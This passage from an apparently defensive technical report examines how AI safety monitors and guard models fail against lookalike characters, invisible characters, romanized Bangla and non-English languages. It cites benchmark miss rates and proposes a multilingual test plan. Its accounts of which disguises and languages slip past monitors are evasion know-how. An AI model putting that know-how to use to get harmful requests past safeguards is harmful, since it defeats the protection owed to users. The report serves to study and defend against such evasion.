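The order of the top combinations is less certain than the failure of the worst one. Mady and colleagues trained each detector once, and when they trained one configuration from three random starting points, its results varied by as much as 10.68 points. The winner led fully normalized training and checking by 2.05 points. The winner also came first among the four detectors with the extra measurements, which gives the ranking some support. But the detectors trained on normalized text had about 35 per cent fewer RAID texts to train on, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

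A team shouldn't train a monitor on cleaned text and then run it on raw text. This can happen by accident if the training team cleans its data and the team running the service doesn't. Training on raw text can also help when the cleaning software misses a character, because the monitor's training data will have included altered text.

Cleaning might help a harm monitor less than it helps a detector of AI-written text. Such detectors often depend on fine statistical patterns, which a few strange characters can disrupt, while a harm monitor can sometimes recognize a threat from the words that remain intact. In the Polish test, lookalikes changed only 5.5 per cent of decisions before cleaning. The cleaning software in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also removes all accents and format characters, which a service that handles many languages couldn't do safely.

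### Training on altered text

Adversarial training adds altered examples, with the correct labels, to the text from which a monitor learns. The raw RAID texts had this effect. The main advantage of adversarial training over cleaning is that nobody has to write a rule to reverse each alteration. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in AI-written texts with synonyms, one detector's success rate fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Cleaning couldn't restore the original words, but a classifier can still learn from such examples.

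The training set should contain ordinary text too. In the experiments on Korean insults, Lee and colleagues found that classifiers trained on both plain and altered sentences generally did better than those trained on only one kind. They also varied how heavily they altered the training sentences. Apart from the full mixture, the set with only two alterations per sentence gave one classifier its best overall results, perhaps because the classifier could still recognize the words while learning how they had changed.

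Adversarial training can make a monitor worse at reading ordinary text. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports results for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on three ordinary examples for every adversarial one. Their accuracy on adversarial text rose by 45.3 and 58.9 percentage points on the ToxiGen collection, but their accuracy on ordinary text fell by 6.1 and 10.9 points on the Jigsaw collection. A training method that works on one collection may not work on another.

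Training on more altered examples may not help much either. When Mady and colleagues trained a detector on roughly six times as many RAID texts, its score rose 0.55 points on RAID's hidden test but fell 3.42 points on another collection.

Cleaning text takes less work than retraining the monitor and is easier to inspect. An engineer can add a missing lookalike character to a table in minutes and see exactly which messages the change affects, while retraining may change decisions that have nothing to do with that character. It makes sense to use cleaning for alterations that can be reliably reversed and training for the rest, and to test both on ordinary messages.

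### Reading rendered images

A monitor could also read a picture of the text, in which a Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin one, so it would need no table of lookalikes. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) built small language models that read all their text as images. When the researchers replaced about one letter in ten with a lookalike, these models kept 54 to 83 per cent of their original accuracy, while two models with ordinary tokenizers kept 26 to 56 per cent.

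The experiment supports the principle, but the models are far from practical as monitors. On unaltered text, even the largest model answered only 34.6 per cent of the questions correctly in the easier of two English tests. The researchers also used only lookalikes that are convincing in their chosen fonts. Performance fell sharply with a font that wasn't in the training data, so an operator who used such a model instead of a lookalike table would depend on the font.

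Pictures helped larger models that accept images with some disguised Chinese characters and hurt them with others. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) also describes changes to a picture that people can't see but that make text-recognition software transcribe it wrongly. An outsider can't easily tamper with a picture that the service itself draws from the stored text, but a picture that a user uploads has no such protection.

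Drawing every word also takes time. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) reduces that time by drawing the words in a vocabulary in advance and looking up the pictures.

A monitor's input should depend on whether a person or an AI model will read the message next. A picture of the message shows roughly what a person will see, but it leaves out zero-width spaces and hidden tag characters, which an AI model may still receive. A monitor that protects an AI model therefore needs to check the code points, even if it also uses a picture.

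## Running monitors in many languages

Cleaning works on altered text that can be restored to an ordinary form, but it can't help with an ordinary message in a language the monitor handles poorly. *SEALGuard* (2025), which presents a monitor for Southeast Asian languages, gives the example of an unsafe prompt that a monitor blocks in English but lets through in Lao. The Lao prompt isn't disguised, and a person who reads Lao would easily understand it.

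An operator can test the monitor on unaltered text first to tell whether it has trouble with altered characters or with the language itself. If it classifies English comments well and fails only after someone adds lookalike letters, the operator needs to clean the input better or train the monitor on altered text. If it fails on unaltered Lao, the operator needs to train it on Lao, translate the messages, or find reviewers who can read them.

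Many speakers of Bangla (also called Bengali) romanize it online, writing it in Latin letters instead of Bangla script. "আমি ভালো আছি" ("I am well") may become "ami bhalo achi" or "ami valo achi". Both spellings use only ASCII characters, so tests for lookalikes, invisible characters and mixed scripts don't flag them. Spelling varies from one writer to the next, so a fixed table couldn't convert the text back to Bangla script.

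### One request in three spellings

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six general language models and several guard models, which are learned monitors that protect an AI model. It used 2,049 prompts in three forms: Bangla script, Latin letters, and a mixture in which English, Hindi or Urdu words replaced about 40 per cent of the Bangla ones. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that each monitor labelled safe.

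| Monitor | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Most of the six language models' misses already occurred with ordinary Bangla script, and romanization added more. For PolyGuard and IndicGuard, romanization roughly doubled the misses. The effect varied widely between models. Command A+'s miss rate rose from 49.2 to 87.8 per cent, while Gemma 4 31B's rose only from 47.4 to 49.1 per cent. None of the six language models is among today's strongest.

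Kabir and colleagues trained BanglaShield, a small classifier, on all three forms. Its near-perfect result probably overstates how well it works. Of the 698 harmless prompts in the test, 576 are customer-support requests that the researchers made from product reviews with fixed templates, so a classifier could separate many of them from the unsafe prompts by style alone. The researchers also used software to produce the romanized and mixed versions, which makes them more consistent than what people write.

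*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) suggests a more modest remedy for text that mixes Hindi and English. Its software learns when to give an English toxicity score less weight. In tests on a different dataset from the one used for training, 88.3 per cent of the tenth of messages it ranked riskiest were abusive, up from 84.6 per cent.

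### What the benchmarks cover

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a monitor of the same name for 17 languages and a test set, PolyGuardPrompts, that many later projects use. GPT-4o translated an English collection to produce the 29,000 test items. On this test set, the best version of PolyGuard reached an F1 score of 87.1 out of 100 at recognizing harmful requests, while the best of five older monitors reached 68.0. PolyGuard had an advantage because its training data included translations from the same English collection. The next table gives its F1 scores on four other collections.

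| Collection | English | Other languages, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The scores are always lower outside English. The gap on XSafety is so large, and so similar across the monitors compared, that the dataset may be part of the cause. Because the scores pool languages, a monitor that scores 83 could do about equally well in all of them or fail badly in one.

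Later monitors cover more languages, mostly through translation. *IndicGuard* (2026) used machine translation to build its data for ten South Asian languages and kept the labels from the original sources. *CREST* (2025) trained on translations into 13 well-resourced languages and relies on similarities between languages to cover 100. These methods make broad coverage easier, but a list of 100 supported languages doesn't show how well the monitor works in each.

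The test data is also narrow. *Exstill* (2026) used 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks in six languages, with 45 per cent of the items in English. Its Portuguese results rest on two collections, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX, which both contain translated prompts. A translated prompt may use phrases that no native speaker would write, and it keeps any mistake in the original label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark labelled as harmful many prompts that are benign under HaloGuard's own rules. Such errors make a monitor appear to miss more harmful prompts than it does.

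For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory documents and had language models write prompts directly in each of 13 language settings, without translation. The simplest prompts openly break or follow a rule, while the refined ones look like professional or official enquiries and refer to local institutions.

| Monitor | Unsafe, simple: caught | Unsafe, refined: caught | Harmless, simple: flagged |
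|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 67% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 27% |

These low rates don't isolate the effect of language, because the refined prompts deliberately hide their purpose and some of the rules concern duties of AI developers that a general monitor has never had to enforce. The third monitor in the table also received the relevant rule with each prompt. Still, the F1 score of 89 that Zhao and colleagues also measured for PolyGuard on translated requests is clearly a poor guide to how it handles local rules and phrasing.

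Laboratories publish some results by language in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview is one example. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card's appendix, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84 per cent of requests that broke the rules, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This is encouraging, but it measures the model's own answers rather than a separate monitor's verdicts. All seven languages also have far more text online than Lao or Kikuyu.

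### Changing only the language

A comparison of two languages is hard to interpret if the prompts also differ. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) criticizes aggregate benchmark scores because they often mix the effects of the prompts, the model and the language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 monitors that decide whether an AI agent may take its next step, such as sending a payment. Each monitor reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed step. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept everything else identical to the byte.

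The researchers also ran a placebo, which added a space at the end of the English request and reduced any double spaces to single ones. Even this changed some monitors' verdicts. For the nine monitors with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed verdicts 1.5 percentage points more often than the placebo did, and translation into Amharic 4.4 points more often. English paraphrases had a smaller effect than translation, so most of the effect came from the language rather than the wording.

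| Monitor | Error | German | Turkish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Attacks missed | +3.1 points | +4.3 points | +7.4 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Harmless steps blocked | +4.7 points | +4.1 points | +5.0 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | Harmless steps blocked | +0.3 points | +2.0 points | +2.8 points |

Every clear increase in missed attacks occurred in a monitor with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps. Users of the smaller models would therefore have weaker protection, while users of the larger ones would have more harmless requests refused.

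The strongest monitors, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, barely changed. But Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so it could judge these steps without reading it. Its stability in this test therefore doesn't show that it understands Amharic.

A few requests caused most of the changes. One request in Turkish raised the share of steps blocked by the monitor TS-Guard from 12 to 92 per cent. An operator should look at the worst individual items as well as the average for each language.

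### One threshold for every language

Many services act on a classifier's verdict only when its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, and send all other cases to a person. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in 51 languages, using a threshold of 0.9 and classifiers that match each user's request to one of 59 options, such as setting an alarm.

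For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right option in English (with probability 0.98), Swahili (0.52) and Javanese (0.30). Only the English probability cleared the threshold for handling the request automatically. Over 1,000 requests, the system handled 59 per cent automatically in English, 36 per cent in Swahili and 27 per cent in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Even when three companies' classifiers were right in both English and another language, the English request cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

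The same thing could happen to a monitor, though the study didn't test safety. If the monitor's harm scores are lower in Javanese, a harmful message may score too low to be flagged. If the service sends uncertain verdicts to reviewers, Javanese speakers will wait longer for their messages to appear.

When Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, allowing 5 per cent errors among the requests handled automatically, English still led the average of the other languages by 17.3 to 18.9 points. Changing a threshold can trade one kind of error for another, but it doesn't improve the underlying classifier. Translating every request into English reduced the gap at a threshold of 0.9 to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, though English kept a lead at the 5 per cent error target. A monitor that relied on translation would also depend on the translator to interpret slang and altered characters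 correctly.

### Who pays for crude cleaning

Some cleaning software decomposes each accented letter and deletes the mark. In English this changes "café" to "cafe" and does little harm. But Kikuyu, a language of Kenya, has seven vowels and uses a tilde to distinguish two of them from two others.

| Kikuyu vowel | Code points after NFD | After deleting marks |
|---|---|---|
| i | U+0069 | i |
| ĩ | U+0069 U+0303 | i |
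| u | U+0075 | u |
| ũ | U+0075 U+0303 | u |

Cleaning text can turn two different words into the same string, and a monitor may then flag a harmless word because it matches a listed one. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, rejected this kind of cleaning while preparing text for speech recognition. Gatere corrected encoding errors, such as "å" in place of "ũ", where reviewers could establish the intended letter, and excluded text that remained doubtful. A monitor can't exclude a message so easily, but it can keep the doubtful letter and record it.

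Deleting every mark removes even more from Hindi, which writes most vowels inside words as signs that Unicode classes as marks. "किताब" ("book") becomes "कतब", which has only the consonants.

Tamil and Sinhala need their own rules because what a reader sees as one character may consist of several code points. Unicode calls this unit a grapheme cluster. *grapheme-kit* shows that widely used libraries split the Tamil "ஸ்ரீ" ("Sri") into two clusters and divide joined Sinhala consonants at the joiner. A program that blacks out or cuts text at those points can leave half a character behind.

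Counting code points also distorts measurements. French has about one grapheme cluster per code point, while Telugu has about 0.59. A rule that flags a message when a certain number of code points look unusual therefore treats the two languages differently, as does a test that alters one code point in ten.

Invisible characters pose a similar problem beyond the Persian and Sinhala words described earlier. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, found zero-width characters or word joiners in the ordinary text of 22 of the 40 language varieties they examined. Treating every such character as a sign of evasion could therefore penalize honest writers in more than half of those varieties.

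### Unequal coverage between scripts

Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks, hidden signals that show where a text came from. The watermarks they examined replace letters with lookalikes and insert invisible characters. A secret key determines each choice, so a letter with *k* possible forms, including the original, can carry log₂ *k* bits. For example, a letter with eight forms can carry three bits.

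The watermark's average capacity, including invisible characters, ranged from 7.09 bits per character in English to 2.14 in Khmer. Differences between scripts accounted for 96 per cent of the variation. Among the 11 languages in Latin script, those with more digital resources had no detectable advantage. But languages with few digital resources tend to use scripts with few listed lookalikes. When copying and pasting stripped the invisible characters, a detector needed about two code points of English or Persian to find the watermark, and about 93 of Lao.

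If only a few lookalikes are listed for a script, there may be less room to disguise text from a monitor, or the list may be incomplete. Nemecek and colleagues describe the Unicode Consortium's hand-made list of lookalikes as sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indian scripts.

The standard defences also work better on some scripts than on others. The next table shows how much of the capacity for lookalike letters each defence removed. The Brahmic scripts include Devanagari, Bengali and Tamil.

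| Defence | Latin script | Brahmic and Southeast Asian scripts |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | 39% to 45% | 9% to 23% |
| Test for mixed scripts | 2% to 6% | About 35% |

NFKC is more effective on Latin text because Unicode has so many styled Latin letters, while the mixed-script test is more effective on Brahmic text because many of the lookalikes come from a related script. This comparison is based on shares of hidden capacity, not of real messages, but an operator who has seen NFKC work well in English shouldn't assume it will work as well in Hindi.

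### Rules for each language

Besides number and date formats, CLDR lists the letters that each language ordinarily uses, which it calls exemplar characters. A monitor that checks this list before flagging a letter as unusual would accept ĩ in a Kikuyu word and ß in a German one, but still flag a Cyrillic "а" in either. The lists aren't enough on their own, because people also write foreign names and borrowed words. Nemecek and colleagues used the exemplar characters to find the scripts a language normally uses, but allowed for words in another script, such as a name written in Latin letters in a Japanese sentence.

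Where text appears can further narrow which characters to expect. A support chat for customers in Bangladesh is likely to contain Bengali script, Latin letters and both sets of digits. It is unlikely to contain Tirhuta, a related script with several letters that resemble Bengali ones. A field for order numbers may need only ASCII, while a forum for language learners could contain almost any script.

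All such rules depend on knowing the language, which is often unclear from a short text. The word "Gift" means "present" in English and "poison" in German. A romanized Bangla message has no Bangla letters to identify it, and a message in two languages can't be correctly labeled with just one. An account's language setting offers a hint, but people travel and write in more than one language.

This objection is a good reason not to block a message based on a language guess alone. When the guess is uncertain, a monitor can accept the letters of every plausible language, apply the word lists of each, and send any conflict to a reviewer. This approach loses some accuracy, because a looser character list misses more odd letters and a longer word list matches more harmless words. The language of a longer message is usually clear enough for the monitor to use narrower rules.

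Someone who reads the language should check the rules and the test data, but these checks are often limited. For PolyGuard, Kumar and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 items per language. The raters' agreement on what was harmful was only 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although their majority verdicts on the English and translated versions matched almost completely. Demirkiran and Ernstberger could read German and Turkish, but had to check the Swahili and Amharic requests using translations back into English. The languages in which a monitor most needs checking are likely to have the fewest available reviewers.

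Users also need a way to contest a decision. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as telling users that they should be able to see its safeguards, and directing them to feedback buttons and an appeal form if a safeguard flags a request by mistake. The notice and the form should be in the user's language, and the reviewer should be able to read the original message. The operator can compare how often appeals succeed in each language. A high success rate suggests false alarms, but few appeals may only mean that people didn't understand the notice. Appeals also don't reveal harmful messages that the monitor missed.

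### A test plan

The studies above suggest a test that an operator could run before launch and repeat later:

1. Collect harmful and harmless messages in every language and common spelling, preferably from people who write that way.
2. Make an altered copy of each message, with the same label, and change the same share of grapheme clusters in every language.
3. Add ordinary messages with mixed scripts or necessary invisible characters, such as a Russian comment about an iPhone, as a control.
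4. Run a placebo, such as an extra space, to find out how often verdicts change for no good reason.
5. Fix the threshold and measure the rates of false negatives and false positives separately in each language.
6. Record the versions of the monitor, its tokenizer and its Unicode data.

The matched pairs follow the design of SinoGlyphBench. The control in the third step shows whether the monitor recognizes disguised harm or only flags unusual characters.

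*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) describes two ways to choose a threshold for a watermark detector that would also work for a monitor. In both, the operator picks an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1 per cent, and finds the score that only 1 per cent of harmless texts exceed. The operator can do this once for the pooled texts of all languages, which gives a shared threshold, or separately for each language. If the service will run with a shared threshold, it should be tested with that threshold, because separate thresholds would hide differences between languages that users will experience.

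Each language needs enough harmful test messages to give a reliable miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p* and the test has *n* harmful messages, the standard error, which measures chance variation in the result, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true miss rate of 10 per cent and 200 messages, it is about 2 points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 6 and 14 per cent. With 20 messages, it is nearly 7 points, so the result isn't very informative. In a test of 50 languages, a few will also look bad by chance. Yao and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this.

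The operator should repeat the test whenever the tokenizer or the Unicode data changes, because either can alter what the monitor receives without any change to its rules. The components may also use different versions of Unicode. Nemecek and colleagues used lookalikes from Unicode 17.0, but the Python library that normalized their text had data from version 14.0, so it couldn't convert the newer variants, including some substitutes for common Cyrillic letters. A test in English might well have missed this.

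### A good average with a failing language

Suppose a service tests its monitor on 10,000 harmful messages, split among four languages in proportion to its traffic, and on harmless messages split the same way. All the figures are invented.

| Language | Harmful messages | Missed, original | Missed, altered | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 350 (5%) | 1,050 (15%) | 1.0% |
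| Spanish | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 320 (16%) | 1.2% |
| Russian | 800 | 64 (8%) | 160 (20%) | 4.0% |
| Khmer | 200 | 120 (60%) | 124 (62%) | 1.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 654 (6.5%) | 1,654 (16.5%) | 1.3% |

The monitor catches 93.5 per cent of the unaltered harmful messages, but only 40 per cent of those in Khmer. Altering the messages raises the miss rate by two percentage points in Khmer and ten in English. The increase is smaller in Khmer because the monitor already misses most of the harmful messages there, so comparing only the increases would wrongly suggest that it is most robust in Khmer. Better text cleaning would hardly help in Khmer, since most of the misses occur without any alteration.

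In Russian, by contrast, the monitor catches most of the harmful messages, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless one as it is in English. If the false alarms cluster in comments that contain product names in Latin script, the mixed-script rule is probably the cause, and the operator can relax it without retraining the monitor.

The average also gives the operator little reason to improve the monitor's performance on Khmer. Reducing the Khmer miss rate from 60 to 8 per cent would catch 104 more messages in this test, but reducing the English rate from 5 to 3.5 per cent would catch 105 more and would probably be easier. If each language had to meet a limit separately, such as at most 10 per cent missed and 2 per cent falsely flagged, this monitor would fail on Khmer for its misses and on Russian for its false alarms.
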